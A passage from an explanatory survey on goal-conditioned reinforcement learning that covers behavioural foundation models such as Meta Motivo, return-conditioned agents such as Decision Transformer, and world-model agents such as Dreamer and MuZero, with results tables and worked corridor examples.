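The best-known agent of this kind is Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained it with FB plus a second objective that favours movements like those in 8,902 motion-capture clips. A user can give it a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to copy, and each is converted into a vector z that the same policy takes as input.

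They tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 poses and 990 motions kept out of training. The table compares two sizes of the model with the best agents trained separately for each task.

| Test | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters | Separate agent per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards (average return) | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses (success) | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New motions (success) | 83% | 84% | 94% |

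The smaller model averaged 61% of the specialists' score on rewards, and the larger one averaged 72%. A planner that could try out actions in the simulator scored 179, higher than the smaller model, but it needed at least 30 minutes for a 300-step episode, while the smaller model needed 12 seconds.

Fifty people also compared clips of the smaller model and the specialists. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists more human-like in 4%. The second objective applied to every z during training, so the agent pursues whatever reward it receives in a human style, and z isn't the only influence on its behavior. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo struggles with rewards that call for movements on the ground, which are unlike most of the motion-capture data.

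*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) put a similar policy on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Adding together rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms made the robot do both at once. In simulation, the version built for the real robot did 26% worse on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information about the body's state, but only 2% worse at copying motions. The calculation of z may partly explain the larger drop on reward tasks. It uses a random sample of states, and for one reward function a few of the resulting vectors led to very poor behaviour.

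*OMG* (2026), a paper on a system that turns language and music into robot movements, describes the skills of both humanoid models as close to low-level execution. Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so no reward can make it fetch an object or find its way around a room.

### Goals that the vector cannot express

If the coin-collecting robot has to avoid stairs, no choice of w will help, because φ records only coins and batteries. The robot might still have learned where the stairs are, if they affect its routes to the coins, but its goal input can't represent them. Learned features have the same problem, though it is harder to see. FB treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (October 2026) still describes a reward as features multiplied by a task vector, so the restriction remains.

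An agent may perform poorly on a new reward because it has no suitable policy or because the calculation of z picks the wrong one. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these causes by keeping a trained policy fixed and searching for a better z while the agent tried the task. On 64 tasks with four kinds of model, including Meta Motivo, performance rose by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, which shows that the agents already had better policies than the ones originally selected.

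A test on the G1 complicates the idea that z describes only the goal. Li and colleagues fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the vector for that pose, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better vector, without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The goal was still to stand on one leg, but the robot's body had changed, so the new goal input made up for the network's outdated knowledge of that body.

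Successor features are also slow to learn such changes. Once the corridor has the hatch from cell 1 to cell 5, the weights w stay valid, but every stored policy that goes left from cell 1 needs new predictions for all the cells that lead to cell 1.

### Choosing which goals to serve well

A vector of limited length can't work equally well for every reward. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, works out the best features for an agent that doesn't know its future rewards, assuming its policies stay close to a reference policy. These features are the same for three kinds of random task: reaching one state, collecting rewards spread over all states, and collecting a few scattered rewards. They capture broad differences between regions when the discount γ is close to 1, and fine local detail when it is close to 0. FB showed the same bias towards broad differences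 in the four-room maze, where an agent with vectors of 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. That is ten for the corridor, but infinitely many for a humanoid with continuous movements. With fewer dimensions, some rewards will always have predicted values that can be wrong by any amount. "Any reward" therefore can't be taken literally, although the results for Meta Motivo suggest that many of the rewards people care about are not among those affected.

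They also question whether the circular training works. In an environment with three states and three actions, FB hadn't found an exact solution after 100,000 training steps. Its errors were small, but a problem of that size should have been easy to solve exactly.

Their alternative, one-step FB, removes z from the forward vector. F(s, a) then predicts where the behaviour in the training data leads, and the agent uses this prediction to choose the action that looks best for its reward. One-step FB solved the three-state problem almost perfectly. It also had a higher average score than FB in eight of ten larger domains, though many of the differences were within the noise. The biggest gain was on a four-legged robot, from 246 to 645. Both methods almost completely failed at moving a cube with a robot arm, scoring 2 and 3, while the best method scored 30.

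One-step FB separates knowledge from goals more cleanly, since neither F nor B receives the goal. But the agent improves only once on the behaviour in its data. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may not find the best policy for a new reward if doing so requires several rounds of improvement.

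## Decision Transformer: asking for a return

With successor features, the goal input specifies which reward to pursue. Another kind of goal input keeps the reward fixed and specifies how much of it to collect. This input can be a single number, such as a desired game score, and the same network has to play well, badly or somewhere in between depending on that number.

### Returns as commands

An ordinary value function takes an action and predicts a return. Upside-down reinforcement learning swaps the two, using a *behaviour function* that takes the current state and a command of the form "collect a return of R in the next H steps", and gives a probability for each action. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a practical algorithm.

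In a small environment, we can compute this function by counting. We find every stretch of recorded experience that starts in the current state, lasts H steps and earns R in total. The probability of an action is the share of those stretches that began with it. In an example from the paper, the agent has two actions in its starting state. The first earns 2 and leads to a state where the only action earns −1 and ends the episode, while the second earns 1 and ends the episode immediately. The agent should therefore take the second action to collect 1 in one step, and the first to collect 1 in two steps.

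In larger environments, a neural network learns the function from examples. The input is a state with the return and number of steps that followed it, and the correct output is the action the agent took. Hindsight experience replay relabels episodes in the same way, but with target states instead of returns. Even an episode that scored badly is useful for training, because it correctly shows which actions lead to a low return.

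Srivastava and colleagues trained their agent mainly on the best episodes so far and kept asking it for slightly higher returns. They warn that the finished agent may not reliably follow commands for low returns, because it was trained on low-return episodes only early on.

### Decision Transformer step by step

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applies a similar idea with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The goal input is the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted total reward still to come in the episode.

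Training works as follows:

1. For every step of a recorded episode, add up the rewards from that step to the end.
2. Write the episode as a sequence of tokens: return-to-go, state, action, then the next return-to-go, state, action, and so on.
3. Give the network a stretch of this sequence and train it to predict each action from the tokens before it.

The finished agent then acts like this:

1. The user chooses a target return, which becomes the first return-to-go.
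2. The network predicts an action from the target and the current state, along with recent history, and the agent takes it.
3. The agent subtracts the reward it receives from the target and adds the new target and new state to the sequence.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends.

Suppose the corridor robot now loses 1 point per move until it reaches cell 5. In a recorded episode, it starts in cell 3, moves left to cell 2, and then moves right to cell 5.

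| Return-to-go | Cell | Action |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3 | left |
| −3 | 2 | right |
| −2 | 3 | right |
| −1 | 4 | right |

Cell 3 appears twice, with different actions. A robot trained on this episode will go left from cell 3 if the target is −4 and right if it is −2, so it can take the direct route even though the recorded robot didn't.

The user has to choose a sensible target. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a target that is too low may make the agent imitate mediocre episodes, and one that is too high may take it outside its training data. Some later systems, such as Multi-Game Decision Transformer, set the target automatically.

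### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues first illustrated the method with a shortest-path problem. They generated 1,000 random walks of 10 steps on a network of 20 nodes, with a reward of −1 for each step spent away from the goal node. For this example only, the transformer also predicted returns, and the researchers biased those predictions towards short paths. The resulting paths were nearly as short as possible. About 16% did not appear in the training data, so the model must have joined pieces of different walks. The others could have been copied from segments that happened to reach the goal quickly.

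The main tests included four Atari games, with training data limited to 1% of the experience that another agent had collected while learning. The comparison method, behaviour cloning, used the same network to copy recorded actions but had no return input. Chen and colleagues also tried cloning only the highest-scoring episodes, to see whether Decision Transformer did anything more than that. In the table, 0 is the score for random play and 100 is the score for a professional player.

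| Game | Decision Transformer | Cloning everything | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The return input seems to have helped in Breakout and Pong, although each game had only three training runs and the Breakout scores varied a lot. In the other two games the difference is too small to mean much. The last column is more relevant to the sharing test. The best 10% of the data was not enough to learn Pong, so Decision Transformer must have learned something from the weaker episodes that it could use when asked for a high score.

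This advantage disappeared when data was plentiful. On simulated robot tasks, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7. The transformer isn't essential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a small ordinary network with a return input matches Decision Transformer on most of the simulated walking and running tasks.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the returns they requested against those the agent achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some, including Pong and a running robot called HalfCheetah. In Seaquest, the agent exceeded the best score in its data when they asked for more. This seems unusual, since *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance rises with the requested return up to about the best return in the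 data, then drops sharply.

### Asking for a lucky result

The plots come from environments with little randomness. When luck affects the return, asking for a high return can make the agent choose badly, no matter how much data it has.

Suppose a safe action always pays 0.5, and a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The recorded agent chose each of them 50 times, with typical luck:

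| Action | Episodes returning 1 | Episodes returning 0.5 | Episodes returning 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Every episode that returned 1 came from the gamble. An agent asked for 1 will therefore always gamble, and get 0.2 on average. If the user asks for 0.5 instead, the agent will choose the safe action and always get 0.5. The agent has learned which action came before a given return, but not how likely that action is to produce it.

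Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data, the probability of action a in state s for a requested return g is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent chose a. The fraction is how much more common the return g was after that action than it was overall. Old habits therefore affect the new policy, even if they were bad ones.

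This can make every possible request fail. In a version of one of their examples, action A gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9, but the recorded agent chose it only 10% of the time. Action B gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1, and the agent chose it 90% of the time. Successes with A and successes with B each make up 9% of all episodes, so an agent asked for a return of 1 picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. Always choosing A would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, gives a lower average still.

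*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that this kind of agent can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal doesn't help predict how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 1 from the gamble fails this condition, because the gamble returns 1 only when it succeeds. The paper's method, ESPER, groups episodes by what the agent did, while training the groups to carry no information about luck. It then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the first example, ESPER would label all the gambles 0.2 and the safe episodes 0.5, so asking for the highest label would give the safe action.

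They compared the two kinds of label on three tasks where the best possible average is 1. ESPER scored 1.0 on a simple gambling problem, 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Agents with ordinary return inputs scored −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57.

### When the request works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on returns works under three conditions: the requested return occurs in the data, the environment is nearly deterministic, and the target goes down by exactly the reward received. The gap between the requested return and the average return achieved is then at most

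ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the largest chance that an action has an unexpected result, α is the smallest share of recorded episodes with the requested return from any starting state, and H is the number of steps. For an episode of 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1 give a maximum gap of 1.2. If nothing is random, the gap is zero.

Even then, the agent may need an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic environment where the agent favours the right first move only when asked for a return that the recorded agent almost never achieved. With 20-step episodes, such a return occurs at most once in ten billion episodes. A method that learns from individual transitions would need to see each transition, but not all of them in one episode. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that return conditioning can't in general join good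 pieces of different episodes, despite its success on the shortest-path problem. This is a serious limitation on the sharing test, because a planner can use what it learned about one part of a route in any other route.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that having the agent practise, relabel its new episodes and train again can fail to fix these errors, even in a tiny environment. The agent has one step to reach its goal, which is either state 0 or state 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability 0.6 and to state 1 otherwise, and action 1 does the reverse. The best policy picks the action that matches the goal and succeeds 60% of the time.

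Suppose the agent starts with this policy and trains on its own episodes. Of the episodes that end in state 0, 60% began with action 0, and 40% began with action 1 and ended there by accident. Relabelling treats both kinds as good examples of reaching state 0. The new policy therefore picks the wrong action 40% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. More rounds of training don't bring it back up.

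The guarantees are better when there is little randomness. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated rounds of training converge to optimal policies in deterministic environments, and that a small amount of randomness causes only a small loss after any fixed number of rounds. It extends the second result to unlimited rounds in two special cases, and in general for a version that mixes some random actions into the policy. Farther from deterministic environments, performance can change abruptly when the environment changes very slightly. These results assume a finite environment, unlimited data and no approximation by a neural network. The paper treats Decision Transformer as essentially a single round of upside-down reinforcement learning.

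### Whether agents obey the request

A goal input is useful only if it affects what the network does. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several agents of this type and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. In HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed with the requested return, which is surprising given the near-perfect match in 2021.

Their method, Q-Align DT, adds a value function that estimates the return each action will lead to. During training, the researchers raise or lower the requested return and penalise the agent if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request to one with a higher value. They also train the value function on the actions the agent would choose for higher requests, so that its estimates aren't limited to mediocre behaviour.

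The table gives the typical error (root mean square) between requested and achieved scores, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Training data | Decision Transformer | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, recorded while an agent was learning | 30.93 | 17.80 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre agent | 29.22 | 12.36 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert agents | 19.79 | 1.24 |
| Average over nine datasets with three robots | 21.39 | 9.01 |

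Some of the errors in the first two rows may come from requests for scores that the data couldn't support, since the mediocre agent reaches only about a third of the expert score. That can't explain the third row, where the data includes expert episodes and Q-Align DT follows requests almost exactly. Some of Q-Align DT's improvement comes from an extra network layer that helps it read the return token, but even without that layer, its error is well below Decision Transformer's.

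An agent can score highly without following the user's requests. QT, another agent that Yang and Zhang tested, uses a value function to push its actions towards the highest return, and it learned to get high returns regardless of the return requested. It scored far better than Decision Transformer overall, but its average error in following requests was 34.22.

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Doctor, a system that checks candidate actions against the requested return when the agent acts. Doctor generates candidates for a range of returns close to the requested one, estimates the return from each with a value function, and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the request. The gap between the chosen action's expected return and the request is at most the smallest such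 gap among the candidates plus twice the largest error in the estimates. Removing the check raised the average error from 16.2 to 26.2 in HalfCheetah and from 12.0 to 28.6 for a walking robot.

Doctor also followed requests more closely than Decision Transformer when the researchers removed the best episodes from the data. But it still overshoots some low requests. In a maze example, requests for returns of 10, 40 and 80 produced about 38, 47 and 80.

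Both remedies add an estimate of what each action will achieve. Decision Transformer is trained only to predict recorded actions, and if the state and history are enough for that, training does little to make the network use the return. This may have happened when Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, trained a Decision Transformer to predict the genre of the next film a person would watch, with future ratings as the return. It predicted the right genre 22.1% of the time, compared with 22.0% for a version without a return input.

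Wang then changed the requested return from low to high. Changing only the current return token raised the share of crime films among the predictions by 1.8 percentage points. Changing all 20 return tokens in the history raised it by 23.6 points, but such a history is unrealistic because every step has the same future return. On a second dataset, of anime ratings, neither change had a noticeable effect. Wang also found no sign that higher requests led to better-rated choices. These tests used recorded histories, so they don't show how the system would behave with live users.

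### Inside a one-layer Decision Transformer

When an agent does respond to the requested return, it could be using the number to direct a planner or just to switch between habits. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom looked for the mechanism in a very small model, at Paul Colognese's suggestion. The agent has to reach a green goal square on a grid while obstacles move at random. Hitting a wall or obstacle gives −1 and ends the episode. Reaching the goal gives up to 1, with less for slower routes, and running out of time gives 0.

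The model has one layer. Its two attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP block processes the result. The model receives only the requested return and the agent's current view. The requested return can affect the action only through the attention heads.

Bloom found that the model behaved correctly for three requested returns. It usually failed when asked for −1, survived without reaching the goal when asked for 0, and reached the goal when asked for about 0.9. Between these values, the achieved returns followed an S-shaped curve instead of matching the request, but the training data contained no returns between −1 and 0 and few low positive ones.

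| Behaviour | Asked for −1 | Asked for 0 | Asked for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal square | yes | yes | no |

The first column suggests that the agent acts more from habit than from planning. Walking into a wall is an easy way to get −1, but the agent apparently never learned to do it.

To find out which components were responsible, Bloom replaced the output of each one with its average, so that it no longer responded to the situation:

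- Without the first attention head, the agent entered the goal square from above when asked for −1.
- Without the second head, it walked into obstacles when asked for 0.9.
- Without the MLP, it entered the goal square from the left when asked for −1.

The model thus relied on different components to avoid the goal, depending on the direction from which the agent approached. This suggests a collection of local rules more than a planner that receives "don't reach the goal" and works out what to do. Each rule would choose an action by combining the requested return with what is in front of the agent. Bloom describes the model in similar terms.

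The rule for obstacles, for example, depends on what the second head reads. When the square ahead is empty, the head can read the return token, which pushes the agent to move forward. When something is there, the head reads the agent's view instead, which suppresses moving forward if the object has a high code number. Obstacles had the code 6, three-quarters of the goal's code of 8, and early versions of the model avoided both.

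Bloom calls the work a proof of concept and says the analysis was not very rigorous. He removed some standard parts of the network to make it easier to study and chose training settings that favoured an interpretable model. His methods could also have missed exceptions. He considers the result only weak evidence that researchers could understand larger models this way. He hoped to find something like search in harder tasks such as mazes. A one-layer network that sees only the present moment has little capacity for planning, so the absence of a planner here is little evidence about larger agents.

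His follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, studied a model with three layers and a memory of several steps. The agent sees a ball or a key at the start and then has to walk to the matching object at the end of a corridor. It goes to the matching object when asked for a return of 0.9, and usually goes to the other one when asked for 0. To choose the wrong object consistently, the model has to use the same information about the first object that it uses to succeed. This is a small but clear case of a model using the same knowledge for opposite goals. Bloom had not yet worked out the mechanism, and was still only planning to try redirecting the model by changing its internals.

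### How much, but not which reward

Decision Transformer passes the swapping test in a narrow sense. When it works, the user can change the requested return without retraining and get a different level of performance, including deliberate failure. But the requested return always refers to the reward used to label the training episodes. If that reward counts coins, the user can ask the agent for three coins or none, but not for batteries.

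In an apparent exception from Yang and Zhang, the requested return could set an agent's speed because the training reward already measured speed. Q-Align DT was trained on the usual HalfCheetah reward, which is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a higher return generally means running faster. Yang and Zhang then tested it on running at particular speeds by converting each target speed into a requested return, with no further training. It scored −142, where higher is better, compared with −765 for Decision Transformer and −122 for a method trained on the speed task itself. The user still can't request a particular gait this way.

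Giving the agent a different reward function would require recalculating the return-to-go in every recorded episode and retraining the network. The recorded states and actions would still be valid, but what the network had learned about how to act for a given return might no longer apply.

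## World models with replaceable reward functions

Unlike Decision Transformer, model-based agents learn to predict the results of their actions. When the reward changes, they may be able to keep the model that makes these predictions and replace the rest.

### How Dreamer works

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn to act by practising inside their own world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, which works like this:

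1. An encoder turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a short code z.
2. A sequence model keeps a memory h of what has happened so far and updates it after each action. From this memory, the agent predicts the next code before it sees the next image.
3. A *reward head* predicts the reward from h and z. A second head predicts whether the episode will continue, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the observation.
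4. Starting from a remembered situation, the agent imagines about 16 steps ahead. A policy network, called the actor, picks each action, and the world model predicts the next state and reward.
5. A value network, called the critic, learns to predict the return from these imagined trajectories. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher returns.

Leaving out the randomness, the core of the model is

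hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

predicted zₜ = p(hₜ)

predicted rₜ = R(hₜ, zₜ)

Only the last line mentions the reward. In the real environment, the actor picks actions directly, without planning ahead.

Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged series of easier tasks. But each task had its own newly trained agent, so these results don't show that one world model can serve many goals.

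### What a new reward changes

Suppose a Dreamer agent has learned to reach cell 5 of the corridor, and the reward then moves to cell 1.

| Part | What it has learned | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and sequence model | How the corridor looks and where each move leads | Still correct |
| Reward head | Entering cell 5 gives 1 | Wrong at both ends |
| Continuation head | Entering cell 5 ends the episode | Wrong at both ends |
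| Critic | The value of each cell | Wrong almost everywhere |
| Actor | Go right | Wrong everywhere |

The agent can relabel its stored experience with the new rewards, retrain the two heads on it, and then retrain the critic and actor in imagination. This takes no new experience in the corridor, but strictly speaking Dreamer fails the swapping test because it has to retrain. An agent that instead searches its world model for a good plan at every step would need only the new reward function.

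The first row of the table leaves out a gap in the agent's experience. Episodes used to end at cell 5, so the agent has never moved left from there. If it now has to start in cell 5, its model must predict the result of that move without any data on it. The old reward doesn't appear in the equations for h and z, but it still affected what the agent learned because it determined which experience the agent collected.

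The reward can also affect the world model more directly. Dreamer trains all the parts of the model together, so an error in predicted reward changes the encoder and sequence model as well as the reward head. Hafner and colleagues retrained Dreamer on 14 tasks while preventing either reward and value prediction or observation reconstruction from shaping the model's internal state. Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Most of what the actor needed from the model could therefore be learned without the reward, although agents pursuing that reward had collected the data.

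### Learning the model before the goal

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) removes the reward from data collection too. Its agent, Plan2Explore, explores without any task and receives reward functions only afterwards.

During exploration, the agent trains an earlier version of Dreamer's world model along with five small networks that each predict features of the next image. Disagreement among their predictions indicates that the agent still has something to learn, so it uses this disagreement as a reward and practises inside the world model to reach places where it is high. Pure noise soon stops producing much reward because, with enough data, all five networks converge on the same average prediction, even if the outcome itself remains random.

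When a task arrives, the agent labels its stored experience with the new reward function, trains a reward head, and trains a new actor and critic in imagination. The table shows scores out of 1,000 on some of the 20 simulated control tasks. The agents saw only images, and Dreamer received the task's reward throughout training.

| Task | Random exploration | Plan2Explore | Dreamer with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
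| Two-legged cheetah, running | 1 | 784 | 889 |
| Pendulum, swinging up | 17 | 793 | 829 |
| One-legged hopper, hopping | 12 | 433 | 337 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 130 | 183 | 921 |
| Arm, reaching a small target | 4 | 67 | 438 |
| Average over 20 tasks | 342 | 564 | 695 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score without practising any of the tasks in the environment. It did very badly on a few tasks, including walking on four legs. In a separate test on eight tasks, Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore for 1 million steps and then practise each task for 150,000. It averaged 644, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that received the reward for all 1.15 million steps.

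Another of their experiments bears more directly on agents with a fixed reward. They took the data that a Dreamer agent had collected while learning to make the cheetah run forward, and used it for three other tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. An agent trained on this data did about as badly on the new tasks as one trained on randomly collected data. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. Dreamer and Plan2Explore had the same kind of world model with a separate reward head, so the difference presumably came from the data they had collected. Even if an agent's reward head can be replaced, its world model may not have learned enough for the agent to do well at a new task.

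### MuZero's model of what matters for one task

Dreamer's decoder pushes the model to keep track of everything in view. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, has no decoder. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its model to predict just three things over the next five steps:

loss = reward error + value error + policy error

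MuZero has three networks, trained with a standard penalty on large weights. One turns the game screen or board into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and the reward. A third produces a value and a policy from each hidden state. To choose a move, MuZero tries out sequences of actions in this model, mostly trying actions that the policy gives high probability or that have led to good results so far in the search. It matched the superhuman performance of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had.

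MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. If MuZero controlled the coin-collecting robot and the reward counted only coins, its model could leave out batteries. The hidden state would then lack the information a new reward head needs to predict rewards for batteries.

Later versions depend less on reward. Murphy describes EfficientZero, which adds a penalty when the model's predicted next hidden state differs from the one it computes from the actual next observation. This gives the model a training signal that doesn't come from reward, though it still doesn't require the hidden state to include information about batteries.

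### Why more goals mean a truer model

We can make precise how much a model like MuZero's is allowed to get wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update for a policy π, which takes any function v of the state and returns

(T_π v)(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)

over the actions that π takes and the states they lead to. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same result for every policy and function in the set.

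In the corridor, moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. Consider a false model in which this move leads to cell 5 with probability 0.474 and otherwise leaves the robot in cell 3. When cell 5 is the goal, the values of cells 3, 4 and 5 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 (counting the goal itself as 1). The false model gives the move an average next value of

0.474 × 1 + 0.526 × 0.81 = 0.9

which is exactly the value of cell 4. A planner heading for cell 5 would notice no difference. When cell 4 is the goal, though, cells 3 and 5 are both worth 0.9 and cell 4 is worth 1, so the false model gives 0.9 where the right answer is 1. The second goal has ruled it out.

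Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. If the rewards are known, m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different functions leave at most

|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

free numbers in the transition function, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The policies "always left" and "always right" give m = 2 in the corridor, so this is 5 × (10 − 2k), which reaches zero at k = 5. One of the five functions can be a constant, which every model gets right automatically. So the value functions for four different goals are enough to leave only the true transitions.

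*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can give the correct value for every possible policy under one reward and still be wrong about the environment. Planning in such a model still produces an optimal policy for that reward. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that switches on and off as the robot passes, with no effect on reward. A model can be wrong about the lamp without making any error in value, but it becomes useless if a later task is to leave the lamp on. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training keeps value errors small.

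More rewards would close the gap, because a model that gave the correct value of every policy under a separate reward for each state would also give the correct discounted visits to every state, and these determine the transitions. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect agents with many goals to learn more reusable knowledge than agents with one. However, this reasoning applies to models that meet their training targets exactly, which real models don't do.

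### What MuZero's model learns in practice

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the video game Breakout. They compared the returns each agent's model predicted with the returns the same actions actually produced.

The models predicted the results of the agents' own behaviour almost perfectly one or two steps ahead, but their errors grew as they predicted further ahead. The errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. In pole balancing and landing, models from early in training made large errors when predicting the results of the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such a model is of little use for improving a policy, because it can't accurately predict the results of good behaviour that the agent hasn't tried.

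He and colleagues also had the agents plan using random trial runs inside the model instead of the value network, and without the policy network suggesting which actions to try first. In pole balancing, planning still worked to some degree, but much less well than with a perfect model of the game. In landing and Breakout, it failed completely. Restoring the policy network's suggestions helped a lot, partly because they steered the search towards familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

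This seems to conflict with an earlier result in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search worked as well with MuZero's model as with the real rules, even with 10 seconds of search per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. But the policy network guided that search.

Neither group changed the reward. A new goal would often require actions that were unlikely under the old one, and He and colleagues found the largest errors for such actions. The old policy network's suggestions would no longer help either. MuZero would therefore probably be hard to redirect, even though its world model, search procedure and reward prediction are all in known places.

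### Whether the dynamics receive the task

An agent trained on many tasks usually needs a task input, and its designers must decide which parts of the agent receive it. Zhu lets the task affect the reward but not the dynamics.

TD-MPC2, an agent that Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, doesn't make this separation, because it learns a vector for each task and feeds it to every part of the agent: the encoder, the dynamics, the reward head, the value function and the policy. One such agent learned 80 control tasks involving several different robot bodies, so the dynamics needed some information about which body the agent had. But the same vector also identifies the goal, so the network can learn slightly different physics for two tasks with the same body. What it learns about friction in one task might then not carry over to the other.

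Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, uses a transformer as its world model. The task tokens can attend to the image and action tokens, but not the other way around. The task can therefore affect the model's predictions only by changing which actions the agent takes, as in the real world.

### Planning towards a goal state

Some agents have no reward head. DINO-WM represents each image with features from a large pretrained vision network, which stays fixed, and learns only how actions change those features. The user gives it an image of the desired result, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome resembles that image. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system from Meta, uses a similar method to control robot arms.

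*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical planner of this kind with several world models. The planner generates 300 action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and generates new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out the resulting plan. Like the planning robot in the corridor, the agent needs no further training for a new goal.

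Learned reward predictors can be much less flexible. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models, each in one of five text environments, to estimate how close an agent was to finishing a task. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect match with the true reward and 0.71 for no correlation. A predictor trained on household tasks had an error of 0.21 on those tasks, but between 0.41 and 0.62 in the other four environments. Across all the predictors, error rose by 138% in unfamiliar environments.

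Their alternative, StateFactory, uses a language model to list the objects and their properties in the current state and in the goal state, then measures how similar the two lists are. Its error was 8% lower than that of a language model asked to judge progress directly. However, StateFactory also uses the goal to leave irrelevant details out of the current state's list, so the goal affects both inputs to the comparison.

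### When expert data hides what actions do

Keeping the goal out of a model's inputs doesn't keep it out of the training data. Suppose every recorded robot in the corridor was heading for cell 5 and always moved right. A model that ignores the action and always predicts "one cell to the right" would fit these recordings perfectly. If a planner then asked it about moving left from cell 3, it would predict cell 4, and the planner would never find a route to cell 1. In general, when an expert follows a fixed policy π, the model

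T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

makes no errors on the expert's data, whatever action a it receives.

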